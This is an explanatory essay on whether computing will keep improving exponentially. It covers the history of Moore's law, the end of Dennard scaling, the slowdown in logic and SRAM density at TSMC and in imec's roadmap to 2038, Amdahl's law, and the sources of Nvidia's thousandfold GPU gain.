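# Will Computing Keep Improving, and Will It Keep Improving Exponentially?

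## What it means to keep improving, and to keep improving exponentially

Computers have improved for more than sixty years. The same money, floor space or electricity now provides far more calculation than it did in 1960. Much of the gain comes from the transistor, a tiny switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that holds many transistors and the wiring between them. Groups of transistors perform operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and engineers rate a computer by how many operations it completes per second. An algorithm is the step-by-step method a program follows, and a better one reaches the same result in fewer operations. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which has been about two years since 1975. It is named after Gordon Moore,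 a chemist who later co-founded the chip maker Intel. The law describes a trend that no principle of physics requires.

Forecasters, including those who forecast artificial intelligence, often slide from the claim that computing will keep improving to the stronger claim that it will keep improving exponentially. Computing keeps improving if a stated measure keeps rising, at any pace. It keeps improving exponentially if that measure grows by the same percentage every year, so that its doubling time stays constant.

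### The arithmetic of the two claims

A measure that grows at a constant rate follows the formula

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

where x₀ is the starting level, t the number of years, e the constant 2.718… and g the growth rate. Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line, ln x = ln x₀ + gt, and the slope of that line is g. Hence the habit of plotting computing trends on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means a constant growth rate, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains. The measure has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.693 / g. Growth of 40% a year gives g = ln 1.4 = 0.336 and a doubling time of a little over two years, close to the pace of Moore's law.

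If g is constant and above zero, x rises every year, so continued exponential growth implies continued progress. But progress can continue without exponential growth, because x rises whenever g is above zero, and g can vary or shrink for decades without reaching zero. A slowdown is therefore evidence against a constant rate, but it doesn't show that progress will end. A faster chip every year is evidence of continued progress, but we can infer little about the rate from that alone.

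Suppose a measure rises by 40% in its first year and can take three paths over twenty years. On the first path, it gains 40% every year. On the second, its logarithmic growth rate shrinks by a tenth each year, from 0.336 to 0.303 to 0.273 and so on. The twenty rates add up to 2.96, so the measure ends at e^2.96, or about 19, times its starting value. On the third, it adds the same amount every year as in year one, so it ends at 1 + 20 × 0.4 = 9 times its starting value.

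| Years elapsed | Same percentage every year | Growth rate shrinks by a tenth each year | Same amount added every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 837 | 19 | 9 |
| Ceiling | none | about 29 | none |

All three paths improve every year, and even in year twenty the two slower ones still gain almost 5%. Yet the highest path ends at more than ninety times the level of the lowest. The path with the shrinking rate has a ceiling because its growth rates add up to only 3.36, even over infinitely many years, so it can never pass the level that the constant path reaches in year ten. After two years, though, the paths have barely separated, and ordinary noise in the data would hide the difference.

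### Improvement in what?

For computing, x is usually the density of transistors on a chip, the speed of a single processor, operations per second per dollar of hardware (price-performance), operations per joule of energy, or finished tasks per dollar. These measures do not improve at the same rate.

*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, compared several such trends in about 2014. Clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its work, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Transistors per chip stayed on trend because manufacturers began to put several processors on one chip. Computations per dollar had also stayed on trend up to the time of writing. Main memory (DRAM) kept improving, but more slowly. The capacity of a chip quadrupled every three years for twenty years, then doubled every two years from 1998, and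 doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Its growth rate therefore fell from 0.46 to 0.35 to 0.17. For hard disks, progress stopped altogether for a time, for reasons unrelated to physics. Floods in Thailand destroyed disk factories in October 2011, and the price of a gigabyte rose for a while, then stayed comparatively flat.

Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years on average over sixty years, according to Our World in Data. This average cannot show whether the rate changed during that time.

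Tasks per dollar is the measure closest to what a buyer wants, and it depends on software as much as on chips. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi (2002) quotes Moore complaining that many things took longer after he moved from a 60-megahertz computer running Windows 3.1 to a 196-megahertz one running Windows 95. The new computer performed more operations per second but completed some tasks more slowly. Better algorithms, by contrast, let the same hardware complete more tasks.

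One also has to distinguish better hardware from more hardware. A company can double its computing power by buying twice as many of last year's chips, without getting any more operations per dollar. Moore reported in his 2003 talk *No Exponential is Forever* that over 35 years the number of transistors shipped had grown by about 80% a year and the chip industry's revenue by about 14% a year. The number of transistors per dollar of revenue therefore grew by about 58% a year (1.80/1.14). In natural logarithms, 0.13 of the total annual growth of 0.59 came from customers spending more and 0.46 from transistors getting cheaper. Taking the 80% as the pace of the technology would overstate it considerably.

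Records for the world's fastest supercomputer mix the two in the same way, since a builder can add cabinets as well as use better chips. Denning (2017) says the speed of these machines depends on at least eight technologies besides the chips, and relays a suggestion that their growth may be slowing because the market for them is slowing. A slowdown for that reason would not be evidence of a technical limit.

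### Moore changes the rate

Moore's law, the most famous exponential in computing, has already had two official rates, both from Moore. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one costs less. Past a certain number, however, so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore saw that it had roughly doubled every year and expected the rate to stay nearly constant for at least ten more years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain". Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, notes that the graph behind the forecast had five points.

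Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold. Together these explained a factor of 640 out of total growth of roughly 65,000. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called device and circuit cleverness, chiefly designs that wasted less of the surface. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Over sixteen years, the three rates are 0.187, 0.217 and 0.288 a year, and their sum is 0.692, almost exactly ln 2, which means a doubling every year.

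Moore saw no reason for the gains from larger chips and finer lines to slow soon. But he allowed at most a further factor of four from cleverness, because the tightest designs were already near the maximum practical density. Without cleverness, the sum drops to 0.404, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Moore himself estimated that the count might double every two years by the end of the decade. The revision shows how an exponential rate changes. Several sources of improvement add up to a steady total, and when one runs out, the total settles at a lower rate while the level keeps rising. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the count by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

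Moore predicted the new, slower rate of doubling about right but was wrong about when it would begin. He expected yearly doubling to last several more years because of a new kind of memory chip then in the laboratory. Those chips failed commercially because natural background radiation corrupted them, Mollick writes, and the slowdown began almost immediately.

In 2003 Moore told a conference of chip engineers that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever. In the questions after the talk, which appear in Intel's *Keynote Transcript* (2003), he said that when he last projected the industry's revenue and the world's economic output, the two lines crossed in 2017, when chips would have been the entire economy. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, an extrapolation he had made in 1975, partly as a joke, implied silicon wafers 57 inches across, but the industry had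 reached only 300 millimetres, about 12 inches.

He expected no abrupt end to the growth, only trends that "degrade rather gracefully", and he reminded the audience that he had changed the slope in 1975 "and nobody cared". He was confident that progress would continue, but not that its rate would be permanent. He also admitted that he had misjudged limits before. He had once thought that printed lines would never get smaller than one micrometre, and later a quarter of a micrometre, but manufacturers had gone well past both.

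### Did the law hold, or did its wording change?

Tuomi also argues that Moore's law never accurately described the development of chips, and that it seemed to hold because people kept changing its definition. In 1965 Moore counted components on the chips with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips available. During the 1980s writers began to cite a doubling every 18 months, a figure that Moore disowned and attributed to his Intel colleague Dave House, who had been estimating processor performance. Later versions applied the 18-month figure to computing power in general and then to its price. Moore remarked, as quoted in The Chip Letter, that the name had come to cover almost anything in the industry that looks straight on a logarithmic plot.

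Some of the original data points are weak too. The chip that seemed to confirm the 1965 forecast was a 16,384-bit memory. The historian Robert Schaller credited it with almost 65,000 components, but Tuomi disputes that it held anywhere near that many. Mollick adds that Moore's graph has no points between 1965 and 1968, because the chips of those years fell short of the line. Moore explained the gap in 1979, after Robert Noyce, his partner at Intel, had reprinted the graph in two widely read articles as a plain record of circuit complexity. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is several different laws that replaced one another.

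Tuomi then tested the versions against data. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, about every 33 months in the years after the 80386 processor, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. It then rose sharply when Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. If the number had doubled every 18 months from 1971, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than the 42 million it had.

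The two-year version fits the same data much better. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months. This largely reconciles Tuomi with Our World in Data, which says that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century. The long-run average doubling time is close to two years, but the rate has varied by more than a factor of two for years at a time.

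Tuomi miscalculates how quickly computer prices halved. He cites estimates by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues that desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. He converts these into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months, but those are the doubling times for something that rises at those rates. The correct halving times are about 42, 20 and 16 months, which still change too much for a constant rate. On these estimates, prices fell somewhat faster in the late 1990s than the 18-month rule implies. But Tuomi also cites an estimate by Ariel Pakes that prices fell by only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, so the result depends heavily on how one adjusts for quality.

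Mollick shares much of the criticism, but he did find one long period of steady improvement, in which the density of DRAM chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. That curve accounts for 76% of the variation among 43 chips. He attributes the steady pace partly to foreign competition and to the industry's focus on a few standard products, with firms scheduling production around the expected rate. Tuomi rejects the idea that Moore's law drove development in this way. If Mollick is right, one measure can improve at a constant rate for two decades because companies work to keep the rate constant, and it lasts as long as they can afford to do so.

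The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who holds that information technology in general grows exponentially, misread Tuomi as denying progress. If Tuomi were correct, he replied, then the computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, and the one he had recently bought for $2,000, which ran a billion per second, "never really existed". Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Tuomi used "exponential" in its strict sense, while Kurzweil used it loosely. Kurzweil's two machines show an enormous improvement and a high average growth rate, but showing whether the rate was constant would require data on the machines in between.

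## Smaller transistors: how the rate arose and why it fell

After 1975 Moore expected growth to come mainly from larger chips and finer lines. Finer lines fit more transistors into the same area, and every transistor gives off heat as it works, so doubling the number should double the heat. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) points out that a manufacturer who kept adding transistors this way would eventually melt the chip. For about thirty years the industry largely avoided this problem because smaller transistors could run on lower voltages.

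### Dennard's rules

Nearly all modern chips use a type of transistor called the MOSFET. Current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulator. When the voltage on the gate passes a threshold, the channel conducts and the transistor is on.

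Dennard (1981) recalls that his IBM laboratory set up a small group in 1970 to exploit coming advances in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how a transistor should change as it shrinks and reported results for devices with channels one micrometre long.

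Take a factor k greater than 1. Divide the channel's length and width, the insulator's thickness, the supply voltage and the threshold voltage by k, and multiply the concentration of doping atoms (the impurities that make silicon conduct) by k. Voltage and distance fall together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same. The rest follows in a few steps, which *Scaling*, a lecture by the VLSI Systems Center, BGU, sets out:

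- The gate and channel form a capacitor. Its capacitance C is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it changes by (1/k²) / (1/k) = 1/k.
- The current I through an open transistor is proportional to W/(L·t) × (V − V_T)², where W and L are the channel's width and length, t is the insulator's thickness, V the supply voltage and V_T the threshold. The first part grows by k and the second shrinks by k², so the current falls to 1/k.
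- To switch the next transistor, this current has to move a charge CV, which takes a time CV/I. The delay therefore falls to (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k, and the clock can run k times as fast.
- Power per transistor is voltage times current, which falls to 1/k².
- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit. Power per area is k² × 1/k² = 1, exactly what it was before.

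The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) calls these properties "very convenient". A manufacturer who could print smaller patterns got more and faster transistors with no extra heat to remove. The table uses k = 1.4, which roughly doubles the density. The last column shows the same shrink with voltage and clock speed unchanged.

| Quantity | Dennard's rules | With k = 1.4 | Same shrink, fixed voltage and clock |
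|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | k | 1.4 | 1 |
| Transistors per area | k² | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Energy per switching operation (CV²) | 1/k³ | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Power per area | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame also compare the two cases. With the voltage fixed, the current rises by a factor of k instead of falling, and the transistor can switch k² times as fast. But if the clock speed also rises by a factor of k², power per unit area grows by a factor of k³, or 2.7-fold in one generation.

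Dennard's rules give the gain from each shrink, but not how often shrinks happen. The exponential rate also depended on manufacturers achieving a similar k at regular intervals. With one generation every two years, density doubles every two years and clock speed every four, while the energy of a switching operation halves about every 1.4 years. This is close to the average doubling time of 1.5 years that Our World in Data gives for operations per joule.

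### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is off still lets a little current through, because a few electrons in the source always have enough thermal energy to get over the barrier that keeps the rest out. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. Cutting this leakage by a factor of ten takes at least 60 millivolts of additional threshold voltage at room temperature, and 74 millivolts at 100 °C. This minimum depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size, so shrinking a conventional transistor cannot lower it.

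Current falls by at most a factor of ten for every 0.06 volts below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.6 volts, leakage can be as little as one ten-billionth of the current at the threshold. Dennard's rules with k = 2 would halve the threshold to 0.3 volts, which leaves five factors of ten instead of ten and increases leakage 100,000-fold. This hardly mattered in early chips because they had so few transistors and so much margin, but a chip with hundreds of millions of transistors doesn't have that margin.

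Designers can't avoid this problem by lowering the supply voltage and leaving the threshold voltage alone, because the transistor would switch more slowly. Its current is proportional to (V − V_T)², where V is the supply voltage and V_T is the threshold. If the threshold is 0.4 volts, halving the supply from 1.2 volts to 0.6 reduces this term from 0.64 to 0.04, so the current falls by a factor of sixteen. The charge to be moved only halves, so the transistor becomes eight times slower.

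The gate's insulator also began to leak, because after enough generations it was only a few atoms thick and electrons tunnelled through it. New insulating materials helped, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law*, but leakage still approaches the same order of magnitude as the power a chip uses for switching.

Manufacturers had lowered the voltage more slowly than Dennard's rules required, and in the mid-2000s they almost stopped lowering it. Chips of that time had gates 50 to 70 nanometres (nm) long and ran on 1 to 1.2 volts. Samavedam, in *Innovations to Enable Future Logic Scaling*, shows test transistors from 2021 made at imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip technology with the large manufacturers. Their gates were 22 nm long and their supply was 0.7 volts, whereas Dennard's rules would have put it at about 0.4 volts.

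Semiconductor Engineering seems to be wrong that Dennard's original paper ignored leakage. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, the 1974 paper explicitly mentions the limit, and a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi has a subsection on why the threshold voltage would not scale. The 1995 paper expected relatively little trouble up to 2004, but its guidelines went no further than that year, so it shouldn't be credited with predicting when the voltage reductions would end. Still, engineers had known for decades what would end them, though they were much less sure whether somebody would find a way around it.

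Growth in clock speed slowed the most. Power per area is the number of transistors per area, times CV², times the clock frequency, times the share of transistors that switch in each cycle. With V no longer falling, shrinking transistors by another factor of 1.4 raises power per area by the same factor even at a constant clock frequency, and raising the frequency adds more. Samavedam puts the practical ceiling at about 100 watts per square centimetre. Muehlhauser and Rieber dated the end of exponential growth in clock speed to 2004, and Shape of Code dates the end of any rise to 2007. If clock speeds had kept growing 40% every two years, the 3-gigahertz processors of 2004 would have given way to processors of about 120 gigahertz by 2026, but processors still run at a few gigahertz. Progress in clock speed nearly stopped when its exponential growth ended, though transistor density kept rising.

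### New shapes for the transistor

Leakage limited how far voltage could be lowered, and it also led manufacturers to move away from the flat transistor. As the channel gets shorter, the drain's electric field reaches further into it, and a gate that covers only the top is less able to shut off the current. Manufacturers therefore wrapped the gate around more of the channel. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes this sequence of designs.

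In a FinFET, which the industry adopted around the generation called 14 nm, the channel is an upright fin of silicon with the gate on three of its sides. The gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Designers can make these nanosheets wide to carry more current or narrow to save power. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses this type of transistor in N2, its newest generation, which entered volume production at the end of 2025.

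The complementary FET, or CFET, comes next. Logic circuits combine two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which so far have been placed side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so the circuit takes up less area even if the printed lines get no finer. Intel's experiments suggest that this would shrink logic circuits by 30 to 50%, according to Always Be Curious. But CFETs are much harder to make, and imec expects them in production in the early 2030s at the earliest.

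Imec had planned an intermediate step, the forksheet, which uses an insulating wall to let neighbouring transistors sit closer together. In June 2025 imec still expected this design to extend gate-all-around transistors by another generation, though in its simulations test circuits needed the forksheet just to stay as fast as those of the previous two generations. A year later Ohara (2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露!*, noted that the forksheet had disappeared from imec's roadmap and that TSMC seemed to be heading straight for the CFET, though TSMC had not ruled the forksheet out. Ohara's explanation is that the forksheet saved little space, reduced performance and was hard to build.

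### Logic slows down and memory almost stops

Chipmakers name each generation, or node, of their manufacturing process. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2, and the next full step is A14, where the A stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre. The numbers no longer correspond to any length on the chip, so progress has to be judged by other measures, such as logic density, the number of logic circuits that fit in a given area.

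Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* reports Imec's account that logic density grew by 50% a year from 1998 to 2010 and has grown roughly linearly since. Mujtaba adds that the area of a memory cell therefore halved every year in the fast period, but that doesn't follow. Growth of 50% a year multiplies density by about 130 in twelve years, while halving the area every year multiplies it by 4,096. Imec may have meant that the area halved every generation. At two years a generation, density would grow by a factor of 64, in line with Moore's law. In this account, the change of pace around 2010 seems more reliable than any exact figure for the years before it.

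TSMC made logic 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense from N5 to N3, according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*. The two nodes date from 2020 and 2023, so logic density was doubling about every four years, which is half the historical rate. That is still a great deal of progress, so Mujtaba's further conclusion that logic has not scaled significantly in the past few years is too strong.

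The description fits memory much better. SRAM is the fast memory that designers place right beside the circuits that calculate, so that those circuits can get data quickly. AI processors contain a lot of it. The standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, and on N5 it covered about 0.021 square micrometres (µm²). The cell shrank by 5% on the first version of N3, but returned to its N5 size on the improved version, N3E.

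LaPedus reports in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the SRAM cell did not shrink on N2 either. TSMC still fit about 10% more memory into each square millimetre, reaching 38.1 megabits, by using less area for the circuits around the cells. Nanosheet transistors have a higher ratio of on current to off current, so each shared wire can serve up to twice as many cells, and the memory needs less supporting circuitry. There is little more to gain this way, because even if cells of 0.021 µm² filled the entire area, they would hold only 47.6 megabits per square millimetre. TSMC was already at 80% of that maximum.

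According to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P*, SRAM density rose 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2. Together that is 18% in about five years, a rate at which density would double in 21 years. Logic and memory share a chip, so designers who need both have had to give memory a growing part of the area.

A14 may bring a real reduction in cell area. Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (October 2026), relaying a report by the South Korean outlet ETNews, puts the new cell below 0.017 µm², 19% smaller than before. ITHome's *台积电将于 IEDM 2026 首次公开 A14 工艺细节* (2026) reports that TSMC gives the same limit in a paper for a conference on 12 December 2026. Hardwareluxx, citing notes from a TSMC workshop, puts the density of the whole memory at about 48 megabits per square millimetre, 28% above N2. The smaller cell alone would raise density by 24% (0.021/0.017), so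 this time it accounts for nearly all of the gain. These are still a manufacturer's claims about a process that enters volume production in 2028. Comptoir Hardware notes that an article in late 2024 had forecast a cell of this size for N2.

For logic, TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* announced a density increase of more than 20% from N2 to A14, which the company has since put at 23%. Over the three years from late 2025 to 2028, that is a growth rate of 0.069 per year, or a doubling time of ten years. SRAM density, with a gain of 28% over the same period, would double in a little over eight years. SRAM would for once improve faster than logic, but both would improve far more slowly than at the old rate.

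The density of a whole chip rises less than that of its logic. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* explains that TSMC's chip density figures assume a mixture of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. If these are shares of the area and the analog part does not shrink at all, the same chip on A14 needs 0.5/1.23 + 0.3/1.28 + 0.2 = 0.84 of its former area. Its density therefore rises by 19%, which agrees with TSMC's own figure of 1.2 times. The same calculation for N5 to N3E shows how much the memory stall limited the gain, since logic density rose by 65% but whole-chip density by only about 27%.

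A14 also shows what the industry lost when Dennard's rules stopped holding. Under those rules, 23% more transistors per area means k = 1.11, so each transistor would both run 11% faster and use 19% less power. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 instead offers either 14% more speed at the same power or 23% less power at the same speed, compared with N2P, a refined version of N2. A designer who chooses the extra speed gets about 23% more heat per square millimetre.

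### Imec's roadmap to 2038

In May 2026 imec published a new roadmap for logic. For each node, it lists two lengths that can be used to estimate density. Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks of transistors, all of the same height. The first length is this cell height. The second is the gate pitch, the distance from the centre of one transistor's gate to the centre of the next, which largely determines a cell's width. Width also depends on what the cell does, so height times pitch is only a proxy for area, though a widely used one. The dimensions and years below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Tracks are the metal wires that fit into the height of a cell.

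| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tracks | Height × pitch (nm²) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

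Density rises 3.2-fold in twelve years. The growth rate is ln 3.25 / 12 = 0.098, or about 10% a year, and the doubling time is 7.1 years. Doubling every two years would have multiplied density by 64 in that time. The 22% gain in the first step, from N2 to A14, is almost exactly what TSMC claims for its own process, so the proxy seems to work reasonably well.

Imec, whose business is to find ways to keep progress going, plans for improvement in every generation, but at less than a third of the historical growth rate. In its plan, the gate pitch doesn't shrink between A10 and A5.

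We can split the growth into factors, as Moore did in 1975. The height of a cell is the number of tracks times the distance between them, which falls from 22 nm at N2 to an implied 17 nm or so at A3. In natural logarithms, the total gain is 1.18, with 0.21 from the tighter gate pitch, 0.28 from packing the wires more closely, and 0.69 from cutting the number of tracks from six to three. Nearly 60% of the gain therefore comes from rearranging the cell. This includes stacking the two kinds of transistor, in a design called the CFET, and moving the power wires to the back of the chip, where they no longer take up space needed for signal wires.

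Halving the number of tracks in a cell is largely a one-time gain, because a cell with three tracks leaves little room for further cuts, just as Moore's designers in 1975 had little surface left to save. Finer dimensions alone would raise density by only 62% in twelve years, a doubling time of 17 years. If nothing replaces track reduction after A3, the growth rate will fall again.

The dates are less certain than they appear in the table. TSMC plans to begin volume production of A14 late in 2028, so most of its output would come in 2029. A second imec timeline, reported by Mujtaba, lists 2025 for N2 and 2040 for A3, but these are the years when development finishes, not when production starts. The same 3.2-fold gain over fifteen years gives a doubling time of 8.8 years. Overall, imec's plans suggest a doubling time of between seven and nine years.

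Earlier plans were more ambitious. Samavedam's slides, with data up to 2021, gave a gate pitch of 36 to 40 nm at A7 on a timeline that ended in 2032. In the 2026 roadmap, A7 arrives in 2033 with a pitch of 42 nm, and only A3 gets below 40 nm. Imec has also increased the planned cell height for A10, from 90 nm in the 2025 forksheet version to 98 nm now. The dimensions planned for A3 might also require a newer generation of lithography machines than the one manufacturers are now introducing.

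Products don't always match the roadmap's figures either. Intel's 18A, which belongs to the same generation as N2, has a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of 160 nm in its densest version. Its cell height multiplied by its gate pitch is 26% larger than imec's value for N2.

The calculation includes the CFET, because stacking two transistors inside a cell reduces the cell's height, but it leaves out stacking whole layers of logic on top of each other, which imec lists in a separate row of the roadmap. A second full layer at A3 would double the circuits per square millimetre of the chip's footprint, to 6.5 times the density of N2. The doubling time would then be 4.4 years, still more than twice the historical figure. The manufacturer would have to process twice as much silicon, so the cost per transistor would not fall in proportion. If both layers were as active as the single layer was,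 the chip would also produce twice as much heat, which would have to leave through the same surface.

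## Chip design: parallel, specialised and stacked processors

When clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, manufacturers used the extra transistors of each new generation to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores can do twice the work of one, but only if the work splits into parts that can run at the same time.

### Amdahl's law

Most programs include some steps that have to run one after another. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that these steps limit how much a program can gain from parallel hardware. Suppose n cores can share a fraction p of the program's running time evenly, while the rest has to run on a single core. The program then takes (1 − p) + p/n of its original time, so its speed rises by a factor of

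S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With p = 0.95, eight cores make the program 5.9 times as fast, 64 cores 15.4 times and 1,024 cores 19.6 times. No number of cores makes it 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% takes as long as before. The second core raises the speed by 90%, but doubling the cores from 512 to 1,024 raises it by less than 2%. Such a program keeps getting faster as chips gain cores, but its speed doesn't grow exponentially even if the number of cores does.

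The ceiling is 1/(1 − p), which rises steeply as p approaches 1 and reaches 10,000 at p = 0.9999. In graphics, p is close to 1 because a computer can work out the colour of each pixel separately, and chipmakers developed the graphics processing unit, or GPU, for this work. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, suit the same hardware because they consist mostly of matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a separate sum of products. According to Sinclair's *Accelerator Wall* (2019), a multicore processor runs 4 to 20 threads, or independent streams of instructions, while a GPU runs 32,000. The GPU is more efficient but harder to program.

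### Why specialised circuits save energy

Before a programmable processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally put this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on a GPU. The multiplication and addition in a simple instruction need only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy goes into overhead. The share is even higher on an ordinary processor core. On one ARM design, an instruction takes 250 picojoules, while adding two 16-bit numbers needs only 0.03.

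In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that perform a whole step of matrix multiplication in one instruction. They multiply two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and add a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules, but the overhead per instruction is still 30. Energy per operation therefore falls from (30 + 1.5)/2 = 15.8 picojoules to (30 + 110)/128 = 1.1, a fourteenfold reduction without any change in the transistors.

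Most of that gain is now used up. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, put the overhead in current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

Using numbers with fewer bits also saves energy. Every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, like the digits in long multiplication, so the work grows with the square of the length. For whole numbers, Dally gives 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one, a ratio of about 16. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well.

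Scientific simulations often need 64-bit precision, and the specialisation has hurt them. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top GPUs peaked in 2022 and has fallen since. Progress on this measure has stopped entirely at Nvidia, though not in the whole industry. The best 2025 GPU from its competitor AMD is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic.

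### A thousandfold gain in a decade

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second when running a neural network. Ten years later, the H100 could perform 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times as many, which is equivalent to doubling every year. The trend is called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (NVIDIA, *Heeding Huang's Law*).

In his 2023 talk, Dally split the thousandfold gain into four factors: 16 from number formats, 12.5 from complex instructions such as tensor core instructions, 2.5 from manufacturing and 2 from sparsity. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the list to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion operations per second. Each share below is the factor's natural logarithm divided by the natural logarithm of 1,000.

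| Source | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of growth up to H100 | One-time gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 | 40% | Yes, with two halvings left below 4 bits |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37% | Yes, almost used up |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 | 13% | No, but slow |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 10% | Yes, with some room left |
| Second chip in the package | none | 2 | none | More silicon |
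| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% | |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Developers set two of every four weights (the numbers a network learns in training) to zero, then retrain the network to recover the lost accuracy. The hardware then skips the zeros. A network without this preparation runs at half the advertised speed.

Dividing 1,000 by the other three factors gives exactly 12.5, so Dally may have calculated that figure rather than measured it, though it is close to the fourteenfold saving implied by his energy figures. How much of the gain is credited to number formats and how much to design is also partly a matter of convention. The Next Platform counts the move from 32 bits to 8 as a factor of 4 and credits design with 100. A number with a quarter of the bits needs a quarter of the wiring and storage, but multiplying two such numbers takes about a sixteenth of the energy.

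On either count, one-time gains supplied about 87% of the growth rate. Manufacturing alone would have given a rate of ln 2.5 / 10 = 0.092 a year, a doubling time of 7.6 years. Dally's breakdown is good evidence that designers can keep improving chips while transistors improve slowly, but it is also evidence against expecting the same rate to continue.

Nvidia has halved the number of bits per number three times, from 32 to 4, and only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the bits usually doubles the speed. At that rate, two more halvings would increase speed by a factor of 4, equal to two years of growth at the pace of Huang's law. The gain would probably be somewhat smaller because short numbers need extra data. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit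 scale factor, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per number. With the same scale factors, 1-bit numbers would take up 1.5 bits each, so the data would shrink to a third of its current size instead of a quarter.

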